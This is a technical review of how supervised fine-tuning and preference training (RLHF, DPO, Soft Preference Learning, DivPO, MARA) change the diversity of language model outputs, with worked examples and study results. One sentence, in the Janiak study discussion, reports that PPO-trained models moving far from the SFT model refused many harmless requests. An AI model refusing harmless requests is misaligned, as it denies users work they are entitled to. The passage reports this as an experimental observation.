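Zhang and colleagues estimated $w$ on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then checked whether the more typical one got a higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $w$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

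This is good evidence that raters favoured text to which the base models assigned high probability, but weaker evidence that they favoured it because it was typical. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. The exponent of 6.7 is only illustrative, because the researchers fitted $w$ to log-probabilities per token and to a rating scale, while the formula uses the log-probability of a whole response and a reward on RLHF's own scale.

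Labellers also differ from one another, and a single reward function can't represent those differences. A 60% preference for A could mean that everyone finds the two answers nearly equal, or that 60% of people strongly favour A and 40% strongly favour B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward gap of 0.41 in both cases. A million more labels would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which case applies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* argues that the effects of typicality bias and annotator disagreement on diversity persist as preference data grows.

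### What the DPO loss leaves open

In theory, DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF, so the 98.3% calculation applies to it as well. In practice DPO learns from a limited set of pairs, and its loss for each pair depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This gap can widen even while the probability of both responses falls.

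Suppose the reference model gives the preferred photocopier speech and the rejected retirement speech a probability of 30% each, and all other speeches together 40%. Training could raise the photocopier speech to 50%, lower the retirement speech to 5% and leave the others with 45%. It could also lower the photocopier speech to 10% and the retirement speech to 1%, and raise the others to 89%. The DPO loss for this pair is the same in both cases, because the preferred speech is ten times as likely as the rejected one. But in the second case, most of the probability is on speeches that no labeller compared, which may be better or worse than either of the two.

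Such a shift can happen because the same network computes the probability of every response. If the two speeches share many phrases, an update that makes the rejected speech less likely can make the preferred one less likely too. RLHF partly guards against this because its reward model scores what the language model currently produces. If the language model drifts towards bad speeches and the reward model gives them low scores, training pushes it back. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such check, though pairs for other prompts may limit the drift.

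Pairs with only one label cause a further problem. If a single labeller compared the speeches and chose the photocopier story, the observed preference is 100%, which the Bradley–Terry model can fit perfectly only with an infinite reward gap. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy's odds of producing the chosen speech over the other grow. Early stopping and training on many similar pairs limit this growth in practice, but $\beta$ limits it less than the formula for the optimal policy suggests.

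### Why preference pairs need not cause collapse

In theory, the KL penalty rules out total collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because the probability can be tiny. A model could give an answer that 20% of people prefer about once in a million samples and still satisfy the guarantee.

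A stronger objection to blaming preference pairs is that they contain the information needed to reproduce the population's split. The labels in the A/B example record a 60% preference, and the model reaches 98.3% only because the objective raises the odds to the tenth power. Training may also suppress variety without erasing it. Zhang and colleagues asked aligned models for several responses with their probabilities, rather than a single response. Without further training, this raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

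### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues changed the objective. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, starts from the fact that the reverse KL is the difference between two quantities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the model produces text that the reference finds unlikely. Standard RLHF gives the cross-entropy and the model's own entropy, $H(\pi)$, the same weight, $\beta$. Soft Preference Learning keeps $\beta$ for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy a separate weight, $\alpha$:

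$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

With two answers, the optimal policy is now proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$, the population's preference enters without sharpening. If $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the reference also has little influence. With a reference that favours A 60/40, the model gives A 61% of the time, compared with 69% under the standard objective at $\beta = 1$. Slocum and colleagues also derived a version that needs no separate reward model, by changing the DPO loss to multiply the trained model's log-probabilities by $\alpha$ and the reference model's by $\beta$.

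The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a sampling temperature for whole responses. It preserves their ranking, so a garbled response that was less likely than a good one remains less likely. Ordinary temperature can change this ranking because it flattens every choice of token.

Slocum and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they trained further on HH-RLHF. They compared it with DPO at various temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. The method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. It also did better on six of the nine than the best of several more careful ways of sampling from the DPO model.

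They also trained a Mistral-7B model on a different preference dataset and gave it up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, as the percentage solved in at least one attempt:

| Difficulty | Attempts | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha/\beta = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
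| Easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

The extra diversity helped only on hard problems with many attempts. With one attempt at an easy problem, it reduced the success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The gain was also sensitive to the ratio $\alpha/\beta$. At a ratio of 1.2, the score on hard problems with 128 attempts dropped to 43.1%, below that of standard DPO. With min-p sampling added, which excludes tokens much less likely than the most likely one, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard problems from MATH, a more difficult collection.

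These settings fall far short of proportional representation. At $\beta = 0.1$, a ratio of 1.1 lowers A's share in the A/B example only from 98.3% to 97.6%, and a ratio of 2 lowers it to 88%. Recovering the 60/40 split takes a ratio of 10. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declines at high ratios, although the text stays mostly intelligible.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same objective with the opposite aim of sharpening the distribution, so they mostly tested entropy weights below the standard one. Giving entropy 0.8 times its usual weight lowered average output entropy from 1.32 to 0.98, while 1.2 times the weight raised it to 1.72. Their best scores came from slightly sharper models. A weight of 0.95 raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 28.8 to 30.7. A weight of 0.9 raised the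 GSM8K score from 26.4 to 28.8, but that gain was about as large as the variation they reported for each score. A narrower distribution can therefore help users who want one good answer.

### Choosing pairs and adjusting rewards for diversity

Lanchantin and colleagues left the DPO loss alone and changed the pairs. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), builds a pair for each prompt in four steps:

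1. Sample a pool of responses from the model.
2. Score each response with a reward model.
3. Form a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, using a threshold $\rho$ that sets how far a score may lie from the best or worst in the pool.
4. Take the most unusual response in the high-scoring group as the preferred one, and the most ordinary response in the low-scoring group as the rejected one.

A response counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if another language model rates it as different from the rest. With $\rho = 0$, the method is the same as ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. A higher $\rho$ gives more weight to diversity.

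One test asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before further training, the model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 characters with each model and measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of outputs in the correct format, averaged over the three attributes. Ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs scored 20.4% and DivPO about 45%. When the model generated new pairs as it trained, DPO scored 8.5% and the best version of DivPO scored 54.1%. The paper describes this difference of 45.6 percentage points as "45.6%" more diversity, but DivPO's score is more than six times DPO's.

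The untrained model's score of 24.1% isn't comparable with these, because only 46% of its outputs had the correct format and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The untrained model produced roughly 1,100 different values per attribute, against about 2,000 for DPO on fixed pairs, so that form of DPO did not clearly reduce diversity. DPO with newly generated pairs produced only about 850, even though nearly all its outputs were valid. Lanchantin and colleagues explain that as a model's outputs become more alike, so do the pairs it learns from. SFT on the model's own valid outputs scored 17.4%, below DPO on fixed pairs, so avoiding preference pairs did not by itself protect diversity.

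The character test used the same single prompt for training and evaluation, so it can't show whether the diversity carries over to other requests. A second test used 5,000 story titles for training and 1,000 others for evaluation, and asked for five keywords per story. At $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, with a 6.4% lower quality score. When the untrained model wrote full stories from these keywords, the advantage shrank. Sets of 16 stories contained an average of 814 different words with DivPO's keywords and 708 with DPO's, while the quality score fell from 0.164 to 0.160. The diversity measures in the story tests all concern wording, and a model that is trained towards improbable responses may score well on them by using rarer words rather than different plots.

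GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjusted the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the most probable response $z$ among those that score above a threshold, and gives every response $y$ above the threshold a new reward:

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

In the optimal-policy formula, this bonus exactly cancels a response's low reference probability, so all good responses become equally likely. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both at nearly equal rates.

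GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests with a learned reward model. The forward KL version of MARA produced higher lexical diversity (EAD) than the standard reinforcement learning method MARA builds on (0.57 versus 0.51) and more functionally distinct answers (4.6 versus 3.9). It also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. Semantic diversity was 0.19 with both methods, down from 0.22 before training.

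## What comparisons of supervised and preference-tuned models found

The formula for the optimal policy describes the result of perfect preference training, which real runs seldom achieve. In a study released in 2023 and presented at ICLR in 2024, Kirk and colleagues measured the diversity of models' outputs after each stage of RLHF to find out how much is lost in practice. A few earlier papers had found less varied outputs after RLHF in particular settings, but they relied on self-BLEU. Later work has tested whether the findings hold for other tasks, training methods and ways of measuring diversity.

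### Summaries of Reddit posts

Kirk and colleagues trained their SFT model by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to imitate human-written summaries of about 120,000 Reddit posts. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, and used it to train the SFT model further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They set the penalty strength $\beta$ to 0.05 and used the SFT model as the reference.

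They also tried best-of-16 sampling, which uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes 16 summaries at a temperature of 0.7, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. If best-of-16 lost as much diversity as RLHF, the likely cause would be the reward itself; otherwise, it would be the reinforcement learning.

The test of per-input diversity used 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, sampled from each model at temperature 1. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measured diversity in wording, embeddings measured diversity in meaning, and an entailment classifier measured logical diversity. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less diverse in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but the two models did not differ meaningfully in logical diversity.

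They repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of base models. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, averaged over three versions of the training data:

| Measure | SFT, same post | RLHF, same post | SFT, different posts | RLHF, different posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning (embedding distance) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
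| Logic (entailment and contradiction) | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score about 0.06 for wording, so this RLHF model was close to writing the same summary every time. Unlike LLaMA, the OPT models also lost logical diversity. The loss of diversity on a single post was large at every model size. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters, scored 0.81 for wording after SFT alone and 0.15 after RLHF.

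This is strong evidence that PPO narrowed these models, but narrowing does little harm in summarisation because a post usually has one main point. Kirk and colleagues note that diverse outputs matter less for a summarisation system than for a chatbot.

The evidence that RLHF reduces diversity across summaries of different posts is weaker. LLaMA's summaries were slightly less diverse after RLHF, and the paper presents this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across inputs. RLHF also lowered the diversity of meaning in the four smaller OPT models, for instance from 0.73 to 0.63 at 125 million parameters, but made no difference in the largest. With LLaMA, best-of-16 was at least as diverse across posts as SFT in both wording and meaning. Using a reward model therefore doesn't explain the drop by itself, although the researchers did not report best-of-16 scores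 for repeated summaries of one post.

They also trained LLaMA models with the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. According to the optimal-policy formula, a larger $\beta$ should keep the model closer to its reference, the more varied SFT model. But in the experiment, larger values produced less varied summaries of the same post, and generally worse ones. At least some of these models were therefore probably far from the optimum, and the formula can't account for all of the loss of diversity.

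### Following instructions and handling unfamiliar inputs

For their second task, Kirk and colleagues used SFT and RLHF models from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit for instruction following that is also based on LLaMA 7B. In initial experiments, they saw no meaningful difference in diversity between the two. They suspect this is because their diversity measures suit outputs of about a sentence, and answers to instructions are usually much longer. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than SFT models, and length distorts most diversity scores.

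The source of the demonstrations may matter too. The AlpacaFarm SFT model learned from answers written by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. If those answers lacked variety, a later RLHF stage would have had less diversity to remove. People wrote the Reddit summaries, so the SFT model in that task had a more varied source to imitate.

RLHF did produce better outputs than SFT when GPT-4 compared them with reference answers. It beat SFT on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were not in the fine-tuning data, while best-of-16 beat both methods. Moving from Reddit posts to news lowered the quality of SFT and RLHF summaries by about the same amount, so RLHF was better at summarising in general but not more robust to the change.

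Instruction following gave clearer evidence that RLHF is more robust than SFT. Performance dropped by about the same amount for both models on AlpacaEval, a set of moderately unfamiliar requests. It dropped much less for the RLHF model on requests that combine several steps, such as sorting a list of emotions into two categories and then explaining each choice.

A small check with human raters makes RLHF's advantage on news less certain. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time. Human raters preferred each summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it suggests that the size of the advantage depends on the judge.

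Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between generalisation and diversity. They recommend considering SFT for uses such as story generation, and RLHF for chatbots that will receive many unfamiliar requests. They leave open whether the trade-off is fundamental or a weakness of current methods.

### Later comparisons

A single diversity score per model can obscure the effect of each training stage. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues trained a series of models under controlled conditions, measured the effect of each stage and compared the results with some open-weight models.

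SFT and reward-based training affected token-level and output-level diversity differently, which matters when judging which stage reduced variety. Hypothetically, SFT might teach a model to begin every story with a title and a description of the weather, which lowers token entropy even if the plots still differ. A reward stage might then leave word choice open but give every story a happy ending. A researcher would attribute the loss of variety to SFT if they measured token entropy, but to the reward stage if they compared plots.

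Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to more methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, a study from a student workshop at the EACL conference. They took an SFT model based on LLaMA 7B and the AlpacaFarm data and trained it further with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO separately. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response. ORPO combines the SFT objective with a term that favours the preferred response and uses no reference model.

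The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and averaged three measures of diversity, in wording, meaning and logic. All the methods were about equally diverse on this average. On the embedding-based measure of meaning alone, PPO, DPO and KTO were less diverse than the SFT model at temperature 1, but ORPO was not. The SFT term in ORPO's objective may explain this, since ORPO also stayed closest to the SFT model in conciseness.

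This result qualifies the earlier finding of no difference in instruction following. With the same base model and the same kind of SFT data, semantic diversity did fall, but averaging three measures hid the loss. The loss may also have been small because the researchers tuned PPO to stay fairly close to the SFT model. They limited the KL divergence after noticing that models that moved further away refused many harmless requests.

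The preference stage also greatly reduced inappropriate answers. On one set of harmful prompts, the SFT model gave them 91% of the time, compared with 46% for ORPO, 34% for KTO and about 2% for PPO and DPO. This comparison favours the preference methods because Janiak and colleagues included safety examples in the preference data but not in the SFT data.

Other recent results are mixed. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) finds that RLHF reduces diversity in most of its tests, which include two-turn conversations with 16 samples at each turn. However, its starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the tests measure the effect of further preference training on a finished assistant. The paper also reports poor results for Soft Preference Learning, which weights entropy separately. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method produced the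 lowest diversity of all the methods compared and lower-quality output than the starting model.

*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports almost no loss of diversity. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the share of distinct words after PPO stayed within 0.04 of its value after SFT. PPO still had an effect, raising the reward of a 360-million-parameter model on simple stories from 1.69 to 2.41. But the PPO stage lasted only 250 steps, and a count of distinct words wouldn't show whether stories share a plot.

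### Demonstrations against demonstrations plus preferences

In all the comparisons of RLHF with SFT so far, the preference-tuned model had also been through SFT, so the experiments can't show how a model trained only on demonstrations would differ from one trained only on preferences.

Suppose a base model gives the equivalent of eight equally likely answers to a question, SFT reduces this to four, and DPO then reduces it to three. SFT accounts for four of the five lost answers, but a study comparing only the SFT and DPO models would correctly report that the SFT model is more diverse. A reader might then wrongly conclude that only preference tuning reduces diversity.

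A preference-tuned model can also inherit a loss of diversity from SFT. If SFT cuts one style of speech from 20% of a model's answers to 1%, and labellers like all the styles equally, the optimal policy keeps that style at 1%. The preference-tuned model has also had more training than the SFT model, so some of its further loss of diversity might have occurred if the developers had continued with SFT instead.

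Researchers use this design partly because a base model often continues a prompt instead of answering it, which gives labellers little worth comparing. The design also works well for the narrower question of what the extra stage does to an SFT model. Kirk and colleagues started PPO from the same SFT model they used for comparison, so the large drop in diversity on individual posts shows PPO's effect in their setup.

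Measuring the base model as well would show how much diversity each stage removes. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 and found that DPO usually lowered the Vendi score further in the Instruct branch. But this comparison can't show what DPO would do without SFT before it. Testing that requires a model trained only on preferences, and ideally another that gets a second round of SFT in place of the preference stage.

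*Learning How to Cube* (2026) includes a model trained only with DPO, though on a very specialised task. The models choose how to split hard logic problems into easier ones. SFT trained them to imitate a teacher's choices over whole solution attempts. The first split became more varied after SFT, but not after DPO alone. When DPO followed SFT, entropy fell from 1.93 to 1.78 bits, equivalent to a drop from 3.8 equally likely choices to 3.4.

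Demonstrations increased diversity here, and later preference training slightly reduced it. The remaining diversity was useful because separate runs solved different problems. The model trained with both stages solved an average of 47.4 benchmark problems per run, but 53 different problems over five runs. A fixed splitting rule averaged 51.6 per run but also solved only 53 in total. The result fits the claim that demonstrations protect diversity, but choosing how to split a formula is far simpler than writing an essay. Also, finding that DPO did not raise diversity is weaker evidence than finding that it lowered diversity.

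*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) used human writing for both SFT and DPO. SFT trained the model to imitate teachers' texts, while DPO trained it to prefer human texts over model-generated ones. If human demonstrations were enough to restore human variety, SFT should have had a clear advantage.

Neither supervised fine-tuning (SFT) nor preference tuning generally made the models' teaching much more diverse. The exception was SFT on essay feedback, which changed the mix of teaching strategies but overused some of them. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the SFT model's comments, compared with 27% of the human comments it was trained on. Within each type of comment, the model also used a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary. SFT alone can therefore fail to reproduce the diversity of its training data.

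### Counting only good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that diversity scores should count only variety among acceptable answers, because ordinary scores ignore quality. They find that preference-tuned models often have more of this "effective semantic diversity" than SFT models.

The study's main test uses 108 programming prompts that describe an input but don't specify what to do with it. For example, one prompt is for a function that takes a list of groups of four numbers. One program might add up the numbers, and another might return the largest. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on all the test inputs, even if their code differs. The score is the number of different valid programs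 divided by the number of programs sampled.

Suppose an SFT model and a preference-tuned model each write ten programs:

| | SFT model | Preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 4 | 9 |
| Different valid programs | 4 | 6 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Different programs as a share of valid ones | 100% | 67% |

The preference-tuned model repeats itself more but still supplies more distinct programs that work. The score is the product of two shares:

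$$\frac{\text{different valid programs}}{\text{all programs}} = \frac{\text{valid programs}}{\text{all programs}} \times \frac{\text{different valid programs}}{\text{valid programs}}$$

Preference tuning raises the score if it increases the valid share by a larger factor than it reduces the distinct share. In the example, the valid share is 2.25 times as high and the distinct share falls by a third, so the score rises by half.

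Shypula and colleagues compared models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, using 32 samples per prompt and three styles of prompt. They report differences as Cohen's $d$, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. In this table, a positive number means that the preference-tuned models scored higher than the SFT models:

| What counts in the programming test | Reinforcement learning against SFT | All preference tuning against SFT |
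|---|---|---|
| Embedding diversity, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −1.86 |
| Different valid programs among all samples | +2.49 | +0.77 |
| Differences in behaviour among valid programs only | −3.12 | −1.31 |

Whether preference-tuned models are more or less diverse than SFT models thus depends on how the measure accounts for quality. Preference-tuned models score higher in the middle row because many more of their programs run. In the last row, the SFT models' working programs also differ more from one another, so their extra variety doesn't come only from broken programs.

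The advantage comes mostly from reinforcement learning. DPO alone produced a gain of 0.39 over SFT, which was not statistically significant. These comparisons are also affected by training the models in stages. The DPO models had already been through SFT, and the researchers classified any model trained with both DPO and PPO as a PPO model, so the PPO gain over SFT may include the effects of both DPO and PPO.

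The result also depends on the quality threshold. SFT models lead when there is no threshold, as in the embedding row, but preference-tuned models would lead almost automatically if the threshold were so high that SFT models almost never met it. The threshold in this study is low, since a function that ignores its task and returns the first number it receives counts as valid. The findings therefore concern programs that run, and can't show which kind of model produces more programs that somebody would want to use.

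For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rate each story's quality and the similarity of each pair, both between 0 and 1. There is no threshold here. The score of a pair is the quality of one story times the quality of the other times their difference:

$$d = V_1 \times V_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

This formula gives quality a lot of weight. Two mediocre stories with a quality of 0.6 and a difference of 0.6 score 0.216, while two polished stories with a quality of 0.9 and a difference of 0.3 score 0.243, so the more uniform pair scores higher. If the formula multiplied the difference by the pair's average quality instead, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.27, and the more varied pair would score higher. The judge may also favour the polished style that preference training tends to produce, which would further raise the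 scores of preference-tuned models.

The paper reports large gains in effective diversity on this task, with a $d$ of 0.96 for DPO over SFT and 2.76 for reinforcement learning over SFT. The raw scores in its appendix are hard to reconcile with these figures. The DPO model scored higher than its SFT counterpart in only six of 12 pairings, and both groups averaged 16.9 out of 100. The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher in four of nine pairings and averaged slightly lower.

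In one comparison, preference tuning made stories better but more alike, with no clear gain in effective diversity. When the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote stories without examples in the prompt, its quality score rose from 58.6 after SFT to 88.8 after DPO, while the score for how much the stories differed fell from 60.2 to 30.7. The combined score went from 19.8 to 18.1. These are raw numbers, and the result is less firm than the programming one.

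Even for programs, the ranking may depend on how many samples a user draws. Suppose 90% of a preference-tuned model's programs are valid and spread evenly over 8 behaviours, while 40% of an SFT model's programs are valid and spread evenly over 100. Ten samples would yield about 5.6 different valid programs from the preference-tuned model and 3.9 from the SFT model. A hundred samples would yield about 8 and 33. Shypula and colleagues used 32 samples per prompt, and the models trained with reinforcement learning were still ahead at that number. A user who can test programs automatically and discard the failures could draw thousands, and would then gain more from the variety among working programs, where the SFT models lead.

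## What direct imitation does to diversity

If 60% of demonstrators answer a question with A and 40% with B, the best possible model under the SFT objective also gives A 60% of the time. The usual RLHF objective would raise that share to about 98%. In practice, though, several groups have found that SFT makes models' answers less varied, and some have designed new training losses to prevent this. Whether researchers find a loss of diversity depends mainly on how many demonstrations the model learns from and which baseline they compare it with.

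### Why SFT reproduces the demonstrator's split

SFT minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log q(y)$ over the demonstrations, where $q(y)$ is the model's probability for response $y$. Let $p$ be the distribution of the demonstrator's responses to the same prompt. With unlimited demonstrations, the average becomes an expectation that splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

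The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the demonstrator, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the forward KL, which reaches zero when $q$ equals $p$. In the A/B example, a model that gives A 60% of the time has a loss of 0.67, all of it entropy. A model that gives A 98.3% of the time has a loss of 1.64, because it assigns very little probability to B, which appears in 40% of the demonstrations.

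Language models predict one token at a time, but the same result holds for whole responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so adding up the token losses gives the loss for the response. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) uses this to show that SFT minimises the forward KL between the demonstrator's and the model's distributions over complete responses. Matching the distribution of partial responses instead would give earlier tokens more weight.

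Each demonstration contains only one answer, so it may seem odd that training on such examples produces a 60/40 split. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe what one update does to the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the model gives A a share $s$, a demonstration of A raises A's logit in proportion to $1-s$, and a demonstration of B lowers it in proportion to $s$. The average push on A's logit is

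$$0.6(1-s) - 0.4s = 0.6 - s$$

which is zero only when A's share is 60%.

### The conditions for an exact match

This result rests on six conditions:

- The data contains enough independent demonstrations for each kind of prompt.
- The demonstrators represent the target population, and developers keep their answers in the original proportions. If developers keep only the most popular answer, or use another model's answers, SFT will match that narrower or different source.
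- The model is flexible enough to represent the distribution, unlike the single bell curve in the example of speech lengths.
- Training comes close to the lowest possible loss on new demonstrations. Stopping too soon leaves the model near its starting point, while too many passes over a small dataset lead it to memorise individual answers.
- The prompts and partial answers in use resemble those in training. SFT trains the model to continue the demonstrator's text, so its own errors can build up during generation.
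- Users sample at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens.

A preference-trained model that met similar conditions would still give A too often. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides a diversity gap into a part that comes from imperfect training, which more data can shrink, and a part that comes from the objective, which is zero for SFT.

### What ten demonstrations do

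Suppose someone estimates the shares of A and B by counting ten demonstrations. Six As and four Bs would give the right collision probability of 0.52. Eight As and two Bs would give 0.68, and five of each would give 0.50. The estimated share of A is correct on average, but the collision probability depends on the squares of the shares, so errors raise it more than they lower it. For $n$ demonstrations, its expected value is

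$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat p)] = C(p) + \frac{1-C(p)}{n} = 0.52 + \frac{0.48}{10} = 0.568$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate from counting. The expected collision ratio is therefore 1.09, a mild form of mode collapse.

The effect is much larger when many answers are possible. For 100 equally likely answers, the expected ratio is 10.9 with ten demonstrations and still 1.10 with 1,000. Many instruction datasets have only one demonstration per prompt, in which case counting assigns all the probability to the observed answer and the collision probability is 1.

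Language models don't learn by counting answers to each prompt separately. Their parameters affect every prompt, so a model can learn from retirement speeches for a hundred colleagues that such speeches vary. Sharing parameters also introduces bias, because the model may carry over habits from other prompts or from its earlier training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* therefore uses a more general formula. If one repeated the training many times with fresh demonstrations, the average gap in collision probability would be

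$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \text{variance} + \sum_a b_a^2 + 2\sum_a p_a b_a$$

The bias $b_a$ is the model's average probability for answer $a$ minus the target's. The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between training runs, summed over the answers. The last term measures how closely the bias aligns with the target, and is positive when the model's errors favour answers that are already common.

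These are the values for three ways of answering the A/B question:

| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts ten demonstrations | 0.048 | 0 | 0 | 0.568 |
| Always uses a 50/50 split | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Always uses a 90/10 split | 0 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

Variance and squared bias can only raise the collision probability, but alignment can raise or lower it. A model trained on too little data may therefore be more or less diverse than its demonstrators.

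### How close a well-trained model must be

The same paper proves that a model close to its target can't have a very different collision probability:

$$|C(q) - C(p)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The proof uses the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. A collision probability averages a similarity between 0 and 1 over pairs of answers, so its values for the model and the target differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of answer pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those pair distributions. That divergence is twice the KL divergence for single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

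If the forward KL is 0.01, for example, the collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of KL, so SFT has this guarantee mainly because its target is the demonstrators' own distribution.

The guarantee weakens for long answers because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. A mismatch of 0.005 per token comes to 1 over 200 tokens, and the bound then no longer limits the collision probability. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for the computer programs in their own experiments.

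### Synthetic languages, surveys and programs

To measure variance and bias directly, the researchers invented two languages in which they knew the exact probability of every next token. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes. Models for one language started from random weights and spread their probability widely, with an average collision ratio of about 0.24. Those trained on the smallest datasets stayed over-dispersed, but most of those trained on more data showed mode collapse.

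For the other language, the researchers first taught each model to favour 32 common tokens, which gave it an initial ratio of about 5.2. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences, the average ratio was still 4.5, mainly because the models varied so much between runs. These results show that imitation can err in both directions, although mode collapse was more common. The two settings also used different languages and model sizes, so the results don't isolate the effect of the starting model.

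The next experiment used answers from the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked one survey question with lettered options. The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on the respondents' answers. They compared the chance that two model answers would match with the share of respondent pairs in the same demographic group that agreed.

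Before training, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey. These are the medians for the GSS:

| Model | Before training | Highest at any training-set size | Largest training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |

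On all three surveys, the largest training sets brought every median to between 0.99 and 1.02. With early stopping, about 3,000 answers were enough to bring every median within 10% of the human level. That is only about eight answers per GSS question, so the models probably applied some of what they learned from one question to others. Training on very small datasets can reduce diversity. Qwen3.5-2B's typical diversity on the GSS matched people's before training, then fell to less than half that level before recovering.

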